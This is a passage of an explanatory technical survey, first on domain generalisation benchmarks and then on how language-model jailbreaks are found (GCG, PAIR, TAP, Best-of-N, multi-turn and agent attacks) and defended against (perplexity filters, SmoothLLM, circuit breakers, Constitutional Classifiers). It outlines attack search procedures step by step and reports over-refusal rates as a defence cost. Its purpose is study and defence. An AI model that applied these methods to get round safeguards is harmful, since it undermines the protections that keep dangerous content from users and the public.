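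As α approaches 1, the weight on s grows without limit, and training pushes the risks in all domains towards the same value. The method then becomes a way to find invariant patterns, and on the coloured digits it reached 71.4% after a warm-up. But smoothing can also change which model the method selects. In the five-hospital example, the bell curve gives 80% quantiles of 20.0 for A, 25.0 for B and 19.0 for C, so the method selects C instead of B. With so few domains, the selection can depend as much on the assumed shape of the curve as on the data.

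For that reason, Eastwood and colleagues tested mainly on datasets with many domains. The iWildCam task is to identify animals in photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. OGB-MolPCBA has over 40,000 small groups of molecules for training and about as many for testing. The table shows the loss on test domains.

| Dataset and method | Mean | 90% quantile | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
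| iWildCam, ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| iWildCam, CORAL | 1.27 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| iWildCam, EQRM with α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| iWildCam, EQRM with α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, ERM | 0.051 | 0.13 | 16.04 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, EQRM with α = 0.90 | 0.052 | 0.12 | 10.81 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, EQRM with α = 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.11 | 7.16 |

On the molecule data, the mean loss rose slightly and the loss in the worst group fell by more than half, which is the intended trade. However, the groups contain only 3.6 molecules on average, so one or two unusual molecules may determine which group is worst. On iWildCam the mean improved too, although the objective is not designed to improve it. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that images from the test cameras are harder to classify than those from the training cameras.

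We can read α as a probability of success only if future domains come from the same population as the training domains. Eastwood and colleagues propose sampling the training domains from that population, for example by labelling images from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals before deploying a system to all US hospitals. Camelyon17, with three training hospitals, falls far short of this.

### Ordinary training as a rival

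*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), with eight specialised methods on seven datasets. Its test suite, DomainBed, ran every method under identical conditions, which meant training 45,900 networks. No specialised method improved on ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. The paper's version of ERM also beat the best published results it was compared with, reaching 85.7% on PACS against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. Earlier papers had often compared a new method with a weak version of ordinary training.

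Much of the dispute since then concerns model selection, the choice of settings and of which trained network to keep. Normally a developer picks whatever does best on held-out data that resemble the test, but in domain generalisation no such data exist. DomainBed compares three rules:

| Data used to select the model | ERM on PACS (%) | ERM on coloured digits (%) | IRM on coloured digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
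| Held-out images from the training domains | 85.7 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| One training domain left out at a time | 83.3 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 87.1 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On the coloured digits, IRM leads by nearly 12 points only when the researcher selects models with data from the test domain, which a real developer would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that selecting models with held-out images from the training domains is misleading too. Those images contain the same unreliable patterns as the training images, so the rule can favour models that use them.

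The selection rule also affects MBDG's apparent advantage on PACS. Robey left out one training domain at a time and reported 85.6% for MBDG and 83.0% for ERM. But ERM reached 85.7% in DomainBed with the first rule, so MBDG's advantage there is no larger than the effect of changing the selection rule. The Camelyon17 gain is much too large to be explained this way.

Eastwood and colleagues offer another defence of specialised methods, arguing that average accuracy hides improvements in the worst domains. Their iWildCam and molecule results support this. The real-image datasets in DomainBed have only four or six domains each, too few to measure a quantile of performance across domains. On five of these datasets, their method, EQRM, had an average accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 64.6% for CORAL.

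### Large pretrained models and doubts about the benchmarks

Pretraining has since made some of these benchmarks nearly obsolete. CLIP learned to match images with captions from the web. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained with ERM on the features of a large CLIP model reached 98.59% on PACS. A specialised method raised the score of a smaller CLIP model from 96.70% to 96.79%, and gains were marginal or absent for the largest models.

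Specialised methods can still help on harder datasets. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average of 79.0% over five datasets, against 74.3% for ERM with the same CLIP network. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) reports a gain of only 1.1 points over ERM on three datasets, and says existing benchmarks have too few classes and images to test such models properly.

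A more basic objection is that the "unseen" domains may not be unseen. The web is full of sketches and cartoons, so CLIP probably learned from many of them. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, scoring each by how much its images and class names differed from ImageNet's. The model did worse on datasets that differed more, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was −0.61 for the class-name score alone and −0.10 for the image score alone, so unfamiliar-looking images alone do not explain the failures.

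Son and colleagues also trained CLIP to forget DomainNet, a collection that includes clip art, paintings and sketches. Its accuracy on clip art fell from 64.3% to 53.0%, and its average accuracy on the 33 other datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. But its accuracy on ImageNet also fell by more than five points. Because the procedure damaged the model more generally, we can't tell how CLIP would have done if it had never seen such pictures.

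Testing a model on newer data may not show whether it can handle data from a new source. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested forecasting models on data from after all of them were released, and still found signs that they benefited from pretraining on similar data.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed exercise for models that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. They trained 7,402 networks and describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That fits their sentiment-analysis results, where the best method scored 66.60% and ERM 65.63%, better than their results for diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, where the best method reached 78.23% and ERM 69.90%. Models trained directly on the target motors scored 99.87%, so the best method closed less than a third of the gap between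 ERM and those models. The ranking of methods also changed between tasks. One method that did very well at recognising actions in kitchen videos came last on motors, below ERM.

### Natural shifts and deliberate attacks

Training for new domains and training against attackers use much of the same mathematics. Robey's model-based robust training, which came before MBDG, is adversarial training with G(x, δ) in place of x + δ. One version uses gradient steps to find the style that causes the highest loss, as PGD does for pixels. A second tries several random styles and trains on the worst, and a third trains on random styles without choosing among them.

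Robustness to pixel attacks did not carry over to these natural changes. On MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds, the second and third versions scored over 99%, while ordinary and PGD-trained networks both scored below 70%. Robey also trained networks on low-contrast photographs of house numbers and tested them on high-contrast ones. The ordinary and PGD-trained networks scored about 30%, and the second and third versions about 60%. The comparison favours the model-based methods, because Robey knew the exact colour transformation in the first test and learned G partly from high-contrast images in the second, which makes the second test closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalisation.

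In both tests, training on random styles worked about as well as training on the worst of several styles. The difference between random and worst-case changes matters much more against an attacker. For example, the classifier that tolerated 99% of random pixel changes kept only 0.71% accuracy under PGD. A new hospital's stains aren't chosen to fool the classifier, so training on varied examples can be enough.

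The same difference determines whether a quantile is a sensible goal. A developer who expects the model to be used at a random hospital might reasonably prefer model B in the example above, because its error at the 80% quantile is only 12%. If an attacker could choose the hospital, what would matter is model B's 35% error at the fifth hospital.

Natural shifts are harder to test in one respect, because a new domain requires new real-world data. The 94.8% on Camelyon17 comes from 85,054 test images, all from one hospital.

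## How are jailbreaks of language models found?

Developers train language models to refuse by fine-tuning them on harmful requests paired with suitable replies. As with image classifiers, such training gives little protection against inputs unlike the examples. It also makes harmful answers less likely without removing the model's ability to write them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe refusal as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". They sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, without using any attack. By a fairly strict automated standard, the model complied with half of the requests, although some of its answers were incoherent.

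Another gap arises because these models write one token at a time, with each token depending on the text so far. A refusal usually comes in the first few words. If the reply opens by agreeing instead, the most likely continuation is often the content the user asked for.

A jailbreaker faces the inner half of the min-max problem, which is to find an input that makes the model fail. But they can't change text in tiny steps, and they can't tell from a judge's yes-or-no verdict whether a failed prompt came close. Researchers have tried using the model's gradients, having a second model write the prompts, and repeating attempts many times.

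### Gradient-guided token search

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a harmful request. It replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a loss that has a gradient:

$$L(s) = -\log p(t \mid q, s)$$

Here q is the request, s is the suffix, and t is an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request. The restatement matters because a suffix could otherwise succeed by changing the subject to something harmless. The search repeats four steps:

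1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every position in the suffix, which estimates how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss.
2. List the most promising replacements for each position.
3. Pick several hundred single-token swaps from these lists at random and run the model on each to get its exact loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible swaps. The gradient narrows them down enough that testing 512 per round works well. Step 3 is necessary because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one.

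On the open model Vicuna, GCG produced the exact target opening for 88 of 100 harmful strings, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt, an older method that considers only one position per round. GCG needs the model's weights, but an attacker can find one suffix that works widely by adding up the losses over several requests and several open models. Such suffixes succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of requests to Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Most of these suffixes look like gibberish, so a filter for improbable text can catch them.

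### Search by an attacker model

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses one language model to write readable jailbreaks for another. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, designed it for attackers who can only send prompts and read the replies. It works as follows:

1. The attacker model receives the harmful goal and advice on persuasion, such as using role-play or appealing to authority, and writes a prompt.
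2. The target model answers the prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. A judge model classifies the answer. If it is a jailbreak, the search stops.
4. Otherwise the attacker model receives the failed prompt, the answer and the score, assesses what to improve, and writes a new prompt.

The standard version of PAIR runs 30 searches in parallel for up to three rounds each, or at most 90 queries. In Robey's thesis, a successful PAIR jailbreak of Vicuna took about 34 seconds and cost $0.03 on average, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a graphics card. PAIR succeeded on 88% of harmful requests to Vicuna, 73% to Gemini Pro, 48% to GPT-4, 4% to Llama 2 and 0% to Claude 2. These are all older models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

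Trying a variety of prompts contributed more to the method's success than refining them. Most successes came on the first or second query of a search, and the role-play instructions alone accounted for 82 of the 88 jailbreaks of Vicuna. GPT-3.5, the most capable attacker model, did worse than two open models, possibly because its safety training interfered.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which adds more variety to the prompts. In each round, the attacker model writes several new versions of each remaining prompt. An evaluator model discards those that seem unlikely to work, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's answers and keeps the prompts that scored highest. TAP succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 78% for the best earlier method, and used 60% fewer queries. With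 only one new version per prompt, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

### Repeated sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses no attacker model. A program randomly changes a request's spelling and capitalisation, sends it, and repeats until a judge flags an answer or it has made N attempts. The researchers tested 159 harmful requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and checked the flagged answers by hand. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. The attack succeeded on 41% of the requests with 100 attempts at each, and on 78% with 10,000. Randomly changing how text looked in images, or how spoken requests sounded, also produced jailbreaks.

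A prompt that had succeeded once worked again only about 20% of the time. The attack therefore relies more on drawing many answers from a model that occasionally gives a harmful one than on finding a prompt that works reliably. Still, with 500 attempts, randomly changing the prompt made the attack 3.5 to 22 times as successful as repeating the original text. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that the number of attempts, N, is meaningful only if the attempts differ, since a deterministic model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time.

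If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the overall attack success rate (ASR) rises more slowly, because the easy ones succeed early and the hard ones remain. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve −log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ, where N is the number of attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) falls from 0.89 to 0.25, a factor of 3.6. If the curve holds, a million attempts would lower it to about 0.07, which corresponds to an ASR of 93%. Their own forecasts, from 1,000 attempts to roughly ten times as many, were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow such a clean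 law, so the figure for a million attempts is only a rough guess.

The table compares the access and effort that each search requires.

| Search | Access | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | About 256,000 queries per request |
| PAIR | Queries only | At most 90 queries per request |
| TAP | Queries only | About 29 queries per request on GPT-4 |
| Best-of-N | Queries only | Up to 10,000 queries per request; $9 for a run with N = 100 on GPT-4o |

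### A shared benchmark

Early success rates were hard to compare because researchers used different requests, often withheld their prompts, and counted successes differently. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built *JailbreakBench* to fix this. It covers 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories and pairs each behaviour with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with one about businesses that misused donations. The benchmark also stores artefacts from each attack (the prompts, the model's answers and the number of queries) so that other researchers can check a result or replay the prompts against a new defence. A replay is a static attack, so the success rate it measures is only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR.

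Weaker attacks made Llama 2 look much more robust than it was. PAIR succeeded on none of the 100 behaviours and GCG on 3%, but an attack that combined a hand-written template with a random search for a suffix succeeded on 90%. Llama 2 also refused over 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna, so part of its apparent safety came from refusing too readily, which made it less useful.

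### How judge errors distort success rates

Every automated success rate depends on the judge that decides which answers count as jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. The simplest judge counts an answer as a jailbreak if it contains no common refusal phrase. It agreed with the experts only 56% of the time, while the language model Llama-3-70B agreed 90.7% of the time.

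If the true success rate is r, the expected measured rate is

$$r\,(1 - \text{share of harmful answers missed}) + (1 - r)\,(\text{share of harmless answers flagged}).$$

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the measured error rates of three judges.

| Judge | Harmless answers flagged (%) | Harmful answers missed (%) | Measured ASR if the true rate is 10% | Measured ASR if the true rate is 50% |
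|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 64.2 | 9.1 | 67% | 78% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0 | 60.9 | 12% | 24% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.6 | 5.5 | 20% | 53% |

With the phrase list, a weak attack and a strong one look almost equally successful. When the true success rate is 10%, the safety classifier Llama Guard gives a close estimate, but only because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. When the true rate is 50%, it misses more than half of the successful attacks.

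Judge errors may have changed which attack looks better. On the same 100 behaviours and Vicuna model, Robey reports success rates of 88% for PAIR and 56% for GCG with Llama Guard as the judge, while JailbreakBench lists 69% for PAIR and 80% for GCG with Llama-3-70B as the judge. The runs may also have differed in other ways, but neither ranking looks reliable.

The most extreme case comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who tested eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into languages with little training data scored 96.0% when answers were checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a judge that also rated how specific and convincing they were. Of 50 Vicuna answers the researchers read, 31 merely translated the request back into English. The number of attempts also affects the scores. In the same study, an attack that rewrites requests scored 32 points higher than one based on nested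 fictional scenes, but 50 points lower after the researchers changed the number of answers and parallel searches.

Repeated sampling increases the effect of false alarms on the measured attack success rate, because a single false alarm is enough to count as a success. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 11.6% of its answers. If the errors were independent, the measured rate after ten attempts would be 71%. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the inflation smaller. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), correcting for false alarms moved best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest in one comparison. The suggested remedy is to count a success only after several answers to the same request have been flagged.

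A judge that works well on one dataset may do worse on another. GPT-4 agreed with people on 90.3% of the examples in JailbreakBench but only 81.4% of those in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), for models without defences. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Adding harmless framing to a harmful answer changed these judges' verdicts in at least 57% of cases. A low ASR can therefore also result from a poor judge.

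### Attacks over several turns

PAIR's attacker model learns from failures, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target. In a multi-turn attack, the conversation continues, so the attacker can build up context, rephrase after a refusal, or split a harmful task into parts. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, compared the two settings on 15 closed models from five companies, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table shows some of the results.

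| Model | Single-turn ASR (%) | Multi-turn ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |

Across all 15 models, single-turn attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. A low single-turn rate was therefore weak evidence of safety in a longer conversation. Success depended much more on the model than on the attacker's strategy. Average success rates ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, while within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. Turning on reasoning halved the multi-turn success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast.

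Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones, probably because the two tests used different attacks. An attacker with several turns could always stop after one, so extra turns alone shouldn't make attacks less successful. The gaps in the table therefore don't isolate the effect of extra turns. An earlier Cisco study of eight open models found multi-turn success rates two to ten times as high as single-turn ones, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

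Cisco has a commercial interest in these results because it sells security products for AI systems. SC Media quotes Cisco's conclusion that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". The study tested models without the filters that companies often add, and the team chose many of the prompts because they were hard to resist. Conley and Chang also relied on existing success labels without rechecking them. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models within the study than for estimating how often attacks succeed against finished products.

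### Jailbroken models that can act

A jailbroken agent can carry out a harmful task itself, for example by sending fraudulent emails or running malicious code, whereas a jailbroken chatbot only gives its user text to act on. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), agents are considerably easier to jailbreak than the models they run on, and simple techniques designed for chatbots often work on them. Some agents don't even need to be jailbroken, and the survey cites a harm score of 82.2% for Mistral Large 2 when researchers gave it malicious tasks directly. One plausible reason is that refusal training consists mostly of conversations, in which a harmful request looks quite different from a series of tool calls.

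An agent may agree to a harmful task and then fail at it, perhaps because the jailbreak confused the model too much to do the work. AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks that take several tool calls, therefore scores how much of the task the agent completes as well as whether it refuses. The survey reports that putting a model inside a coding agent raised the attack success rate by a factor of 1.6 on average, to about 75% in projects with several files, but at most a third of the outputs were malicious programs that ran as written.

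Researchers have also adapted PAIR to robots controlled by language models. Their version checks that the robot's software can execute the model's output, since a harmful plan in plain prose would not move the robot. This version got robots to perform dangerous physical actions that the models refused when asked directly. The search is nearly the same as for a chatbot, but a single successful jailbreak can injure someone before anyone has read the output.

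## Which defences against jailbreaks hold up?

A defence can filter the prompt, change the model, or check the conversation with separate software. No defence has stopped every attacker, but the best ones now take hours of skilled work to break. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK government's AI Security Institute broke every system it tested. For some models, the time needed to break them rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, so the gains probably came from work on safeguards.

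Defences also have a cost for legitimate users, often in the form of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter can catch the gibberish suffixes from GCG, the gradient-guided search. Perplexity measures how improbable a text of n tokens is according to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

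A prompt's perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1/20 given the text before it, and 5,000 if every probability is 1/5,000. The filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above some threshold.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues set a perplexity filter's threshold just high enough to let through harmful requests without a suffix. The filter then caught essentially every GCG prompt on five open models. They also tried an adaptive attack that added a penalty for high perplexity to GCG's loss. Nearly all the new prompts passed when the filter checked the whole text, but only about 20% passed when it checked ten tokens at a time. A heavier penalty made the jailbreaks fail.

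These filters succeeded because the search methods available at the time were weak. *AutoDAN* (2023) introduced an attack that produces readable suffixes, with an average perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary prompts. A perplexity filter would have to reject over 90% of ordinary prompts to push the attack's success rate below 60%. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) and *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) also found that these filters miss fluent attacks.

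The filter offers only this limited protection, yet it also flags a noticeable share of harmless instructions. In tests by Jain and colleagues, that share was 6% when the filter checked the whole prompt and 9% when it checked ten tokens at a time. They suggest giving flagged prompts a further check instead of rejecting them.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomised smoothing to jailbreaks. Their defence relies on the fact that GCG suffixes usually stop working after a few typos:

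1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a random q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Use a judge to decide which replies are jailbreaks.
4. Take a majority vote, and return a randomly chosen reply from the winning side.

If α is the probability that a changed copy no longer jailbreaks the model, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

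If each of three copies neutralises the attack with probability α = 0.8, all three succeed with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and exactly two succeed with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The vote therefore stops the attack with probability 0.896, which rises to 0.994 with ten copies. But if α is only 0.4, voting makes things worse. Three copies then stop the attack with probability 0.352, and eleven copies with probability 0.25.

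To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails if at least k characters of its suffix change, and works otherwise. α is essentially the chance that at least k of the random changes land in the suffix. For example, if the defence changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, at least six changes land in the suffix about 98% of the time.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption rarely holds. An attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change, and levels off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curve is 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, so about 4% of attacks still work after six changes. They assume instead that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. With ε at 0.05, α in the example is at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. Their assumption is more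 realistic, but ε comes from tests of existing attacks, so the formula gives no guarantee against new ones. An attacker could also search for the unusual prompts whose α is below one half.

Attacks in plain language depend less on exact characters, since a few typos leave their meaning intact. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to below 1%, but only halved that of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also built an adaptive version of GCG, which did no better than the original, but this is weak evidence of robustness because they optimised it against an approximation of the defence. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random typos with rewrites that preserve meaning, to defend against both kinds of attack.

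SmoothLLM runs the model on N copies of every prompt, with typos added to each, and the typos make answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on questions about everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids most of this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote across copies finds it safe. As described, though, the variant would also answer an attacker's original prompt when the typos had neutralised the attack in the copies, because the vote would then find the prompt safe. This makes its reported robustness puzzling.

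### Training the model to resist

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, relying on refusal training alone, blocked only 14% of a large set of jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The researchers had deliberately made the set harder by removing prompts that failed even on a model without safety training.

Adversarial training on text would be too slow with a search like GCG. Latent adversarial training avoids the search over words by attacking the model's internal activations:

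$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, h(x)+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here h(x) stands for the activations that prompt x produces, δ is the attacker's change to them, and y is the reply the developer wants, such as a refusal. Activations are continuous, so a few gradient steps can find a harmful change, just as with pixels. But nobody knows which changes to the activations an actual prompt could cause, so training may protect against impossible attacks and still miss real ones.

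*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains a model so that its activations on harmful answers point in directions unrelated to the original model's, while its activations on harmless text and refusals stay the same. If a jailbroken model then begins a harmful answer, its activations change so much that it can't continue coherently, whatever prompt the attacker used. Leaving the refusals out of training made the model more robust but less capable. The method failed against adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study that broke most of the twelve defences it tested.

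A reasoning model can also check a request against a written policy before answering. One version, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason explicitly about which instructions take priority and what the policy allows. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report by the nonprofit FAR.AI, that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, partly because the model has more opportunity to notice a trick. But they also found hundreds of working jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at those models' highest reasoning settings. Reasoning is not enough by itself, though these results don't isolate the effect of training on a policy. Reasoning also slows responses, including those to harmless requests.

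### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate language models that monitor a conversation. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. They then use a language model to generate prompts and answers of each kind, and translate these or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues used these examples to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier updates its estimate of harmfulness after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

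The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a subject. Making a dangerous weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need help with most of them. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting each answer would have a 0.6% chance of getting all ten answers for a ten-step process. Retrying would improve those odds, but a single universal jailbreak would remove most of the difficulty.

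In the first test, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that made it answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for practical use. An improved version blocked over 95% of jailbreaks in automated tests. Compared with an unguarded model, it raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute.

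Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public trial that February, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded model. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over real attackers: they got automatic feedback on their answers, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the trial.

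### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text, or get the model to answer in code words that seemed harmless to a classifier that did not see the prompt. Such tricks can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. But Timm and colleagues cite newer evidence that this loss disappears as models become more capable, so defenders can't count on it.

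The successor reads each answer together with its prompt. To save compute, it first screens every conversation with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations the guarded model has already computed. By one estimate, a probe needs about 20,000 times less arithmetic per token than a small separate classifier. Training smooths the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one suspicious word does not trigger it. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, which works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

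The table compares the designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A "serious weakness" means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| Design | Compute (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
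| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

Participants attacked the last design, which is the final system, for 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find. The evidence that this system is more robust than the older one is fairly weak, because at the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average but still have about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

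The reduction in compute is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. It also reports 87% fewer refusals than the first generation, a fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own measurement of the older design gave a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the reduction only about a third.

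A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, but chemists and biologists probably face a much higher rate. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals for harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### An automated attack on the classifiers

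UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports the first fully automated attack to defeat Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker learns only whether the classifier blocked each prompt. On unseen harmful questions about biology, the average score for detailed answers rose from zero to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic prompting strategies. The search took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. A similar search against the input classifier for GPT-5 cost $210 and reached an average of 75.6%. The announcement doesn't specify which version of Constitutional Classifiers was attacked, but its mention of the 3,700-hour trial suggests the first generation.

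The low price does not reflect most of the attack's difficulty. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and even with its help, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it. The accounts used to attack the GPT-5 classifier were also exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably lose access after repeated flags. UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because hundreds of thousands of similar queries are much easier to spot than a single clever prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added defences against this attack.

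### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Most developers test their own safeguards differently, which makes companies hard to compare. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks against leading models from four companies. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced attacker designed the other 500. They used the attacks on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

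Each attack was first tried on only eight requests per subject to save money. Attacks that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 more, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tried on all 72 requests in the subject. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72. The cost column estimates how much it would cost to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

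| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert design | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
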